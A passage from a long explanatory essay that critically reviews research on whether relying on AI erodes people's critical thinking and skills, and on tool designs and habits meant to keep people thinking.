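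−0.42 (total) = −0.25 (through offloading) + −0.17 (the rest).

On these figures, offloading accounts for about 60% of the association. The analysis assumes, but doesn't test, that AI makes people offload more and that offloading then weakens their thinking. Everyone answered all the questions at once, so it's impossible to tell from the data which came first.

The problem is clear if we reverse the calculation and assume that weak critical thinkers offload more, and that people who offload more then turn to AI. The table shows how much of the association would run through offloading in each direction, calculated from Gerlich's two sets of correlations.

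| Assumed order | Using the correlation matrix | Using the summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI use → offloading → weaker critical thinking | 38% | 57% |
| Weaker critical thinking → offloading → AI use | 83% | 53% |

The reversed story fits one set of correlations about as well and seems to fit the other much better. But a third factor would fit the data just as well, so the fit doesn't show that the reversed story is true. For example, a trait such as dislike of mental effort could have a correlation of 0.81 with AI use, 0.89 with offloading and −0.84 with critical thinking. Multiplying these in pairs gives 0.72, −0.68 and −0.75, the same as the correlations in the summary. The trait would then produce the whole pattern even if AI use, offloading and critical thinking had no effect on one another. A larger survey wouldn't help, because the problem isn't due to chance.

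### Less effort in coursework and at work

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 299 STEM students at five North American universities, who rated their own coursework habits. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection (monitoring their own understanding), 0.41 below on critical thinking and 0.21 below on the need to understand why things work. Previous experience with AI didn't protect them.

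The paper's title refers to AI's "impacts", but Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, not causation. A third factor could well explain the link between AI use and reflection. On a 0-to-1 measure of how closely two scales overlap, reflection scored 0.81 with AI use, 0.84 with trust in AI and 0.82 with enthusiasm for technology. Students who are keen on technology and trust it may use AI more and also see less reason to monitor their own understanding. The researchers included enthusiasm as a predictor of how much students used AI. If it also affects reflection directly, their model may wrongly attribute that effect to AI use.

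The results also don't look much like a general decline. Critical thinking and the need to understand barely overlapped (0.07), so students who reported little of one were not especially likely to report little of the other. Because all the questions were about coursework, a student who lets AI do the assignments could truthfully report reflecting little on them while still thinking as carefully as ever about everything else.

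Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and whether six mental activities, such as analysing and evaluating, had taken more or less effort than without AI. They tended to report less effort, especially when they had confidence in the AI. People with more confidence in their own ability to do a task reported more critical thinking.

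This survey, often cited as evidence that AI damages critical thinking, measured how much effort people thought they made on particular tasks. It did not test their ability, and everyone surveyed used AI, so there were no non-users to compare them with. Cognitive offloading reduces effort by definition, so people who offload work to AI would report less effort even if their judgement were intact.

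Some of the workers' effort had also shifted from finding information and drafting text to verifying what the AI had found and adapting it to their needs. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may still have thought carefully about whether to change it.

The survey paper does raise a concern about long-term effects, citing Bainbridge's argument that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle the exceptions, so they lose the practice that would have prepared them. This is a good reason to suspect that reduced effort could eventually reduce ability, but the survey didn't follow anyone long enough to find out.

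### Essays under EEG

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people assigned to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person used the same method in three 20-minute sessions spread over four months. Participants wore an EEG cap, which picks up the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, and the researchers calculated how closely the signals at different points were connected.

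Connectivity was strongest overall among people who wrote without tools and weakest among those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing.

The study popularised the term "cognitive debt", the hypothesis that saving mental effort now weakens ability later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to 1992, when Cunningham compared shipping immature software to borrowing, because it saves time at first and causes trouble later. The term now has several meanings. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, applies it to the reduced brain engagement itself, while some software researchers use it for a team's fading understanding of its own code. If it means reduced engagement, anyone who saves mental effort is in debt by definition.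 The more worrying claim, that they will be less able to think later, needs separate evidence.

The recall result is weak evidence of cognitive debt. It isn't surprising that people couldn't quote sentences ChatGPT had written for them. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that understanding an essay matters more than reciting a line from it. The original researchers asked participants about their arguments but didn't report the answers. The search-engine group could also quote their essays about as well as the group with no tools, though they should have done worse if cognitive debt simply grew with the amount of outside help.

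A fourth session came closest to testing for a lasting effect. Eighteen people returned and swapped methods, so former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which they interpret as under-engagement.

This is weak evidence because so few people took part, and they were split between two groups. Nobody wrote without tools in all four sessions, so there was no proper comparison for the former ChatGPT users. Stanković and colleagues add that people were writing on topics they had seen before, which may have changed how they worked. They also found that the paper contradicts itself about memory. In the results, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, but the discussion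 reports the reverse.

They also object to the statistics. By their calculation, a study of this kind needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The researchers ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if there were no real differences, about 50 of those tests would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold. The researchers corrected for this in some cases, but the paper is unclear about how or where. They also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of these connections didn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the group without tools.

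Kosmyna and colleagues call their study preliminary on the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, and note that they recruited participants from a few large universities close to one another. The study had not been peer reviewed when they released it in June 2025.

Even a flawless version of the first three sessions wouldn't show that anyone's brain had deteriorated. Someone who takes the lift uses their leg muscles less than someone who climbs the stairs, but to find out whether their legs had weakened, you would have to watch both people climb the stairs several months later. Writing with ChatGPT is an easier task that involves more reading and less composing, so people's brain activity should look different while they do it. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy, shifts in attention or lower motivation. "Atrophy" would mean that people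 had become less able to do the same task without help, and only the fourth session tested for anything like that.

### Following the same people for months

A longitudinal survey, which follows the same people over time, could help separate the explanations. Researchers would record people's AI use and test their critical thinking, then do both again six months later. If heavy users ended up with lower scores than light users who started at the same level, that would suggest AI was weakening their thinking. If people with low scores at the start increased their AI use the most, that would point to reverse causation.

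The influence could run both ways. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine AI use weakens students' intellectual habits, which makes them rely on AI even more. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) explore this kind of feedback mathematically in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Their model tracks two abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, and lets AI change how each affects the other. Under some assumptions, the stable healthy state disappears once reasoning contributes too little to building knowledge. Under others, the two abilities rise and fall in cycles. The model can also represent AI improving people's thinking. The model shows that a runaway decline is mathematically possible, but Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a hypothesis and an open empirical question.

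They also describe the long-term evidence on AI as limited. Kosmyna and colleagues followed the same people for four months, but the ChatGPT group spent only about an hour in total writing with AI during the first three sessions. Participants' other AI use during those months could easily have mattered more. The 30-month study of Chinese secondary students measured how well they had learned their school subjects, and they could have fallen behind in those without becoming less critical in general.

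Longitudinal surveys have problems too. People often improve on a test because they have taken it before, which could hide a decline. Some participants drop out, and those who have lost patience with difficult questions may drop out first. Other circumstances can also change during the study. Someone who starts a stressful job may use AI more and have less energy for careful thought, and researchers could easily mistake the effect of the job for an effect of the AI.

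## When is it reasonable to let AI do the thinking?

Better studies could show how much skill people lose by relying on AI, but not whether the loss matters. Most people can't make their own clothes or find a square root by hand, and few mind. Anyone who objects to letting AI do the thinking therefore has to explain why this loss would be worse than those.

### The case for handing thinking over

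One defence of offloading is that the tool is part of the user's mind, so the user hasn't handed anything over. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. To get to a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. If they are right, testing people without their AI is as unfair as testing Otto without his notebook.

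A chatbot doesn't fit this argument well. As Margondai and colleagues explain, Clark and Chalmers's conditions include automatic acceptance, and Otto trusts his notebook without checking it. People ought to check what a chatbot tells them, so a careful user is consulting it, as they would an adviser. Otto also wrote the notes himself, and no company can change them overnight. Margondai and colleagues prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic acceptance. The term comes with a warning that people may lose the ability being extended, or that the extender may manipulate them.

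Specialisation provides a more practical argument. Patients don't learn cardiology before trusting a cardiologist, and people who rely on one another's expertise achieve far more than people who work everything out alone. If an AI is better than any expert a person can afford, refusing its help to stay independent means settling for worse help or none. Offloading can also free effort for other tasks, as in Storm and Stone's experiments with saved word lists.

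But when patients rely on cardiologists, somebody still knows cardiology. If the cardiologists rely on AI too, eventually nobody might know it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model of this problem. Under the model's assumptions, a doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge, whereas an AI answers the question and adds nothing. The AI eventually gets worse too, because it draws on the same shared knowledge. Shared knowledge collapses in the model only if people cut their own effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. The assumption that AI never adds to shared knowledge is too pessimistic.

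People have had similar fears before and been wrong. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of King Thamus, who objected to the invention of writing because people would stop using their memories and would seem wise without being so. Yet hardly anyone thinks that literacy made people worse at thinking, as Margondai and colleagues point out. Calculators also did little or no harm to most pupils' mathematics.

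This record is a good reason to doubt predictions of general mental decline, but it is weaker evidence about particular skills. Thamus was probably right that readers would memorise less, but they gained much more than they lost. People kept doing much of the work themselves with both writing and calculators, so neither case shows what happens when they stop.

### What people need their own skill for

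People need some skill of their own to notice an AI's mistakes and to manage when it isn't working. These reasons for keeping skills would weaken if AI became reliable enough. The philosopher Avigail Ferdman gives a reason that would apply even if AI were perfect. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), she argues that developing and using human capacities, such as the capacity to reason, is part of living well. Someone who always receives the right answer could therefore still be worse off. She calls the problem structural because people's surroundings affect whether they use their capacities, so individuals can't easily solve it by trying harder.

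Ferdman's argument applies to some skills more than others. Few people are worse off because they can't do long division, and a person who stops doing one kind of reasoning may do more of another. The argument is most convincing for decisions about how to live. When someone chooses between a better salary and a shorter commute, the right answer depends partly on what they want, which they may only discover by thinking it over. A chatbot can't be "95% accurate" about such a choice in the way it can about capital cities.

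Some skills also matter because later learning depends on them. An adult who forgets how to add fractions loses little, but a pupil who never learns will struggle with algebra. Such gaps may stay hidden for a long time. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents a model in which people who rely on AI perform acceptably on familiar tasks and show weakness only when the tasks change. The model is a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments in which people did well with AI and worse once it was gone.

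### When does checking pay?

Suppose a person answers 70% of some set of questions correctly without help. They can consult an AI that is right either 95% or 50% of the time. They could accept every answer, or check each one and redo any that look wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formula for this. If a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the person catches and h is the person's own accuracy, then

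accuracy = a + (1 − a) × c × h.

The person keeps the AI's right answers and corrects some of its wrong ones. The table compares someone who catches 60% of the AI's errors with the same person after their checking skill has declined and they catch only 20%.

| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70% | 70% |
| Accepting every answer | 95% | 50% |
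| Checking, catching 60% of errors | 97.1% | 71% |
| Checking, catching 20% of errors | 95.7% | 57% |

The decline lowers performance by only 1.4 points with the better AI but by 14 with the worse one, which the person would now do better to ignore. To do better with the worse AI than alone, they would have to catch at least 57% of its errors. People therefore lose most from weak checking when the AI is unreliable.

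The formula overstates the benefit of checking, because it assumes that people never reject a right answer. Suppose they wrongly reject 10% of the better AI's correct answers and redo them, getting 30% of those wrong. That lowers accuracy by 2.85 percentage points, more than the 2.1 points gained by catching the AI's errors, so accepting every answer would have been more accurate. The formula also assumes that people do as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the others, but those questions may be hard for people too.

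On these numbers, relying on the AI can look worthwhile even if it causes a large loss of unaided skill. If years of accepting the better AI's answers reduced the person's own accuracy from 70% to 50%, they would still average more than 70% overall unless the AI was unavailable more than about 55% of the time. That average is enough to decide the question for trivia but not for flying, because a pilot may need the skill on the one flight when the automation fails, and an average gives that flight no extra weight.

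Checking the AI's work and doing the task alone also take effort, and the person who saves that effort may not be the one harmed by the mistakes. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that succeeds 65% of the time and a worker who succeeds 75% of the time. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. Suppose the effort of doing the task takes 2 points from the worker and 30% of that, or 0.6 points, from the employer. Doing the task is then worth 2.5 points to the worker and 6.9 to the employer. If the worker can't spot the AI's errors, letting the AI do it is worth 3.1 to the worker but only 4.9 to the employer. The worker is right to delegate given these incentives, and doesn't do so out of laziness or bias.

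### How often do current models guess?

People rarely know how likely an AI is to be right about a particular question. The same model may be right 95% of the time on one subject and 50% on another. Shaw and Nave found that people accepted wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones. It would help if models flagged uncertain answers.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it either gets wrong or declines to answer. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon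 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% means that a model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it can't answer and declines the rest, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one has a rate of 59% and the other 4%. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while the second gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38. Someone who accepts every answer, and gets 70% of the declined questions right alone, would score about 71% with the first model and 87% with the second. The second model's user does better because it declines most of the questions it can't answer, so the user knows to work those out alone.

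Higher accuracy doesn't make a model guess less, either. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the accuracy part of the same test. But these rates don't describe everyday use. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy. The questions also test what a model can recall without search tools, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and a model that can look things up should guess less often.

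For factual questions, it is reasonable to accept an AI's answer if the AI is clearly better than you at that kind of question and a mistake would do little harm or be easy to fix. When a mistake would be serious, it makes sense to check the answer, but only if you are good enough at checking to improve on it. A novice may do better to ask another expert.

### Can reliance feed on itself?

Judging each answer separately could still mislead people. If they practise less because they rely on AI, they may lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they rely on it even more. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe this loop.

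Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, track a person's skill S and their reliance R, the share of tasks they give to the AI. The AI's own skill is A, and all three run from 0 to 1. With the notation simplified, the equations are:

rate of change of S = S(1 − S) × [(1 − R)(1 − S) − d × R × S]

rate of change of R = k × R(1 − R) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, the tasks people do themselves raise their skill and the tasks they delegate lower it. The number d sets how strongly disuse lowers skill. If S and R are both 0.5 and d is 2, practice adds 0.25 inside the brackets and disuse subtracts 0.5, so skill falls. In the second equation, reliance rises when the AI is more skilled than the person and falls when it is less skilled, at a speed set by k. The factors outside the brackets keep S and R between 0 and 1. They also make people with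 almost no skill learn very slowly, which reflects the assumption that learning depends on what people already know.

In this model, nearly everyone ends up either fully skilled and using no AI, or with no skill and delegating everything. With d at 2, a person whose skill matches the AI's at 0.5 will become fully skilled if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and lose all their skill if they start by delegating more. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, that person's limit drops to 11% or lower. A better AI is therefore more dangerous, because it stays ahead of the learner for longer. The collapse to zero skill depends on people adjusting how much they delegate. Someone who always delegated half their tasks would settle at a skill of 0.33.

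Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, add social pressure, so that people rely on AI more when others do. In the same letters, and assuming that everyone relies on it equally, their equations are:

rate of change of S = a(S + e)(1 − S)(1 − R) − b × S × R

rate of change of R = g(A − S) × R(1 − R) + s × R²(1 − R)

Here a is the speed of learning, b the speed of forgetting, g the response to the AI's advantage and s the social pressure. Because of the small number e, people can relearn a skill from nothing, though slowly. In simulations, people keep most of their skill when the AI's ability is below 0.80, but their skill falls to 0.16 when the AI's ability is 0.90. The drop is steepest when the AI's ability is about 0.85. Park and colleagues compare AI benchmark scores with those of human experts and put GPT-4 at 0.86 in 2023, so on their measure AI had passed that level by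 then.

They also tested the argument that AI frees people for harder work. In a version with two skills, people who delegated one to the AI and spent the time saved on the other ended up slightly more capable overall. Once the AI was good at both, both skills collapsed. But that collapse follows from the assumption that people delegate whatever the AI does better. The economic case for specialisation rests on comparative advantage: even if the AI is better at everything, people can still benefit from doing the work at which they are least far behind. They would then keep practising some skills, though not necessarily the ones they most want to keep.

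### How little data the models have

Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate their model's parameters, but their example uses invented data for four periods of 50 tasks each. Nobody has measured d or k in real people, so the one-third limit is only an illustration.

Park and colleagues do use real studies, but they fit each field's forgetting rate to a single result. For Turkish students they take the 17% gap in exam scores after four sessions and calculate

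b = −ln(1 − 0.17) ÷ 4 = 0.047 per session.

A formula with one adjustable number can match any single result exactly, so the match isn't evidence for the model, as Park and colleagues partly acknowledge. The inputs are also doubtful. The Turkish study measured a gap relative to a control group, which doesn't show forgetting, and the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study may be due to differences between patients. For navigation, Park and colleagues infer a 30% loss from a correlation between GPS use and memory, but a correlation can't show how large a loss was. The calculation also assumes that everyone delegated everything, but the Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI.

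Park and colleagues' broader test uses PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for reliance. Their model accounts for 94.6% of the variation. A model with just a starting level for each country and a single shared rate of decline accounts for 96.1%, but they reasonably prefer their own because it needs only 3 parameters instead of 16. Neither result is about AI, and they accept that the fit doesn't establish causation and call the threshold a hypothesis.

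The experiments with fractions give some support to the individual links in the loop, but no study has followed people through the whole loop. AI researchers have also given the subject little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences and found no papers on deskilling.

Both models also oversimplify why people delegate. People in them respond to how well the AI performs and, in Park's, to what others do. Neither model includes practising a skill for enjoyment or because one expects to need it. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and people still study chess. The loop is more plausible at work, where an employer may care only about the result.

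### Could people gradually lose influence?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), worry about society as a whole. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to serve those interests. Companies and governments would each replace people because it was cheaper or their competitors had done it, and people could permanently lose their influence over the future without any AI seizing power or anyone intending it.

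Offloading could contribute to this. Officials who let AI analyse every policy may lose the ability to tell when the analysis is wrong, and voters who get their opinions from AI may be slow to notice that an institution has stopped serving them.

But most people's influence doesn't depend on their skill. Voters can dismiss a government without being able to run a central bank, and shareholders can replace managers whose jobs they couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have leverage because institutions need them. Even a highly skilled population would lose that leverage if AI did the same work for less money. Keeping everyone's reasoning sharp therefore wouldn't prevent the outcome they fear, but laws that kept people in charge might, even if the population had lost many skills.

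AI can also give people influence they never had. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may use a chatbot to understand a lease and challenge an eviction. This tenant has offloaded much more thinking than one who reads the lease unaided, but has also gained more control over their life.

Delegation is safest when people can reverse it. A minister who distrusts an adviser can appoint another, but this helps little if every adviser consults the same few AI models and those models share a mistake. Someone has to be able to recognise the mistake without asking the models. This requires enough people who can still do the work and whom decision-makers will listen to, though not every citizen has to keep every skill. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is too broad to test now, but researchers could measure how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation and whether they are right when they do.

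## Which habits and tool designs keep people thinking?

Most people will keep using AI even if they lose some skill, so researchers have begun testing ways to reduce that loss. The best tests randomly assign people to a remedy and later examine them without AI. Hints, feedback and delayed access have each had at least one such test, but most other advice about staying sharp has had none.

### Asking for hints instead of answers

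Someone stuck on (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 can ask an AI for a hint or for the answer, 11/20, which leaves them nothing to practise. If the hint is that the fractions in brackets need a common denominator, they still have to find one, add, multiply and notice any mistakes.

The largest test of this idea is the Turkish mathematics trial. Its tutor, which gave only hints and also had the correct answers, avoided nearly all of the harm done by a plain chatbot. Other trials of guided AI have had mixed results.

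The evidence is weaker for people who choose hints themselves. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, they did better afterwards than people who wanted answers, but they may have been more motivated or more able to begin with. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to classify 61% of their ChatGPT users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work and 27% as doing both. The 9% who had the AI do the work handed in better essays than the controls at first, but lost that advantage a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. This fits the theory, but only about 70% of the students with access used AI, so 9% of users is roughly seven people.

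Asking AI for hints instead of answers is still sensible for anyone who wants to learn, because it keeps them practicing and takes only a little more time. But it is unclear how much people who usually ask for answers would gain by switching.

AI companies have built this approach into special modes. ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints step by step, while Guided Learning in Google's Gemini explains ideas gradually and checks understanding with short questions, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025). Anthropic's Learning Mode for Claude also relies on guiding questions.

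There is little independent evidence about how well these modes work. *TeachLM* (2025) tried all three in dozens of conversations and judged their teaching "rudimentary". The modes gave away answers, handled confusion badly, talked too much and tended to ask multiple-choice questions instead of open ones. But the check was informal, the testers were developing their own model, and the models they tested (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are now old. The classroom trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone had encouraging results, but Google's own team ran it.

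A British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), tested LearnLM, the Google model built into Guided Learning. When students made a mistake, the researchers randomly gave them either a pre-written hint or a live chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human expert or LearnLM, which was instructed to help students find their own mistakes. A human supervised LearnLM throughout, so the trial is weak evidence about students using such a mode alone at home. Everyone also got some help, so the trial can't show how students would have done without any.

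Even a good learning mode works only if students stay in it. Maier and colleagues cite research in which users got around such restrictions to reach the full answer, and evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system.

### Showing people how much they have handed over

Maier and colleagues therefore left full answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. In their August 2026 experiment with fractions, some participants saw a short message after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. It never told them how much help to ask for. A chart also showed how much of the work they had done themselves.

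Other participants instead earned points for correct answers. They got 10 points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. Another group got both the messages and the points, and two groups, one with AI and one without, got neither.

| Group | People | Used the AI at least once | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Solved alone at the end |
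|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 69% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 67% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 61% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 53% | 10% | 64% |

Across the four AI groups, people who got feedback asked for fewer full answers and then solved 5 or 6 percentage points more of the final problems. The feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for full answers several times in a row. After asking for one full answer, people asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it.

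This is promising but not strong evidence. Maier and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and tested only for effects in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, both results would have narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop in requests was also small, about half a problem per person. That seems too little to explain the whole improvement, so the feedback may also have helped in other ways, such as reminding people to check that they understood. Everyone took the test immediately, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

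The points reduced how often people used the AI but did not improve their scores. People in the points group sought help on 23% fewer problems than people with ordinary access. But when they sought help, they asked for the complete answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for people who got feedback. The group that got both points and feedback used the AI least and asked for the fewest full answers, yet it did no better than the group that got feedback alone. Using AI less is therefore not enough by itself, at least over one session. Someone who gives up useful explanations along with the answers may learn no more than before.

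Maier and colleagues suggest building such feedback into ordinary assistants. An assistant could tell a student that it had solved five integration problems for them that week and had made the hardest choice in each one, then offer practice on that step. They also recommend placing buttons such as "Check my attempt" beside an exercise, so that useful help is as easy to request as an answer.

People whose assistant offers no feedback can try *PAUSE*, a free questionnaire that runs in a web browser. It asks how often they have recently used AI for reasoning, creative work, learning and communication. It also includes two short exercises, spotting the flaw in a claim and thinking of uses for a common object. It scores each of the four areas from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more offloading.

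Mahbub Ul Alam, who created the questionnaire, says there is no evidence that it is reliable or valid. He chose the boundaries between "mild", "moderate" and "strong" because they were easy to read, not because people above them do worse at anything. The questionnaire may prompt someone to think about their habits, but it can't show whether they have lost a skill.

### Trying first and delaying access

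Another common piece of advice is to attempt a task before turning to AI. The theory behind it, called productive failure, is that an attempt makes people recall what they already know and notice what they don't, so they can make better use of an explanation afterward. Someone who sees the explanation first may follow every step without discovering that they couldn't have produced it.

Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested a version of this with 105 students in Barcelona. The students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on each. One group could use a chatbot throughout, and a second had no access to it. For the third, a program decided when to unlock the chatbot, based on the student's time on the task, number of wrong answers and use of AI on earlier texts. The researchers had trained the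 program on simulated students, rewarding it for giving access after a struggle and penalising it for giving access too soon.

After a drawing game to take their minds off the texts, everyone answered nine questions without AI. The researchers discarded one question because it contained an error. Of the other eight, the students with timed access got 5.1 right on average, compared with 4.0 for those who always had the chatbot and 5.3 for those who never did. The students with timed access were also better than those with constant access at judging which of their answers were right.

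Timed access beat unlimited access, but there is no sign that it beat having no AI. The timed group sent an average of 2.5 requests each, compared with 11.3 in the unlimited group, and 43% never used the chatbot. Some students with unlimited access had the chatbot summarise the texts, which nobody in the timed group did. The delay may have helped simply because it made people read the texts.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm of unlimited access, because the researchers strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever they could, even by pasting in the questions. They also assigned everyone in a workshop session to the same condition, and there were only nine sessions, so a few unusually tired or able groups could have affected the result. They didn't compare their program with a simple rule, such as unlocking the chatbot after two wrong answers, which would be much easier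 for a teacher to copy.

Delay didn't help in the Berlin economics trial, but students there spent the wait reading, while those in Barcelona had questions to attempt. Waiting may therefore help only when people spend the time attempting something. A person working alone could write down an answer, even a rough one, before opening the chatbot, which would also give them something to compare with the AI's answer.

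### Deciding before the advice appears

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs.

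The researchers tested three designs meant to force people to think. In the first, people had to decide before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table gives the results for 199 people, with the three forcing designs combined.

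| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who chose the right ingredient despite bad advice. But they didn't improve overall accuracy, which implies that people did a little worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% instead of 72%). People had become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The designs are therefore worthwhile when wrong advice is especially dangerous, but not when all mistakes matter equally.

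The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people handled bad advice best with the designs they liked and trusted less, which is a problem for companies that want customers to come back.

The forcing designs could widen the gap between people who enjoy hard thinking and everyone else, because those who enjoy it benefited most, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy hard thinking improved significantly on the whole task, but both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient. Maier and colleagues found no such difference in who benefited from their feedback.

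These findings concern how well people judge while AI is advising them. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test anyone later without it. In Trattner's experiment with health claims, people who saw the evidence before the AI's verdict were no better at judging new claims a week later, although making a decision first ought to preserve some practice.

### Newport's "cognitive fitness" programme

These designs depend on someone building them into a tool, but the writer Cal Newport recommends habits that people can adopt by themselves. His *Why Reading Matters* argues that people should set aside time every day to read, write and reflect, just as they now schedule jogging or weight lifting. His *In Defense of Thinking* also recommends that they give up social media and leave their phones plugged in when they are at home.

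*Thinking is a muscle* (Daher, 2026) also includes advice to turn the ringer on, so that people can put the phone down without missing anything urgent, and to use AI to support hard thinking but not to avoid it. A listener's notes on michael.team add regular "thinking walks" without a phone and suggest that reluctant writers force themselves through the first ten minutes, because it gets easier after that.

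The advice about phones has the best support. When Castelo and colleagues blocked mobile internet on people's phones for two weeks, participants' sustained attention improved. But such a block is much stricter than leaving a phone on its charger, and even volunteers found it hard to follow. Only 57% of them installed the blocking app, according to Texas McCombs' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. The research on silent phones also suggests that moving a phone to another room does little unless it stops people from picking it up, which it probably would for someone who checks their phone every few minutes.

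Newport's case for daily reading rests on evidence that people read less than they used to. For example, the share of American adults who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. This decline isn't evidence that reading for half an hour a day would restore people's concentration or improve their judgement. Nobody appears to have tested the routine as a whole.

The comparison with exercise also overstates the benefits. Running improves general fitness, whereas practising a mental task mostly improves performance on that task. Reading long books should therefore make people better at reading long books, and writing should make them better at writing. These are good reasons to do both, especially for someone who now leaves most of their reading and writing to AI. The routine is easy to try and unlikely to do any harm, but people who want to keep a particular skill,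 such as programming or diagnosis, should practise that skill.

Newport's advice on AI fits the experiments, but the word "support" is vague. It could mean an explanation, a first draft or a finished argument, which are likely to have very different effects on what a person learns.

### Assistants that ask questions or suggest a break

Chalkidis and Søgaard want assistants to encourage thinking without waiting for users to adopt better habits. They propose "critical AI feedback", in which an assistant sometimes asks users to think about their request, check a fact or complete a step themselves. The simplest way to get this is to add a paragraph to the assistant's standing instructions, as they did with the model DeepSeek V3.2. When someone asked for a recipe, the ordinary version immediately wrote a long answer, while the altered one asked questions first.

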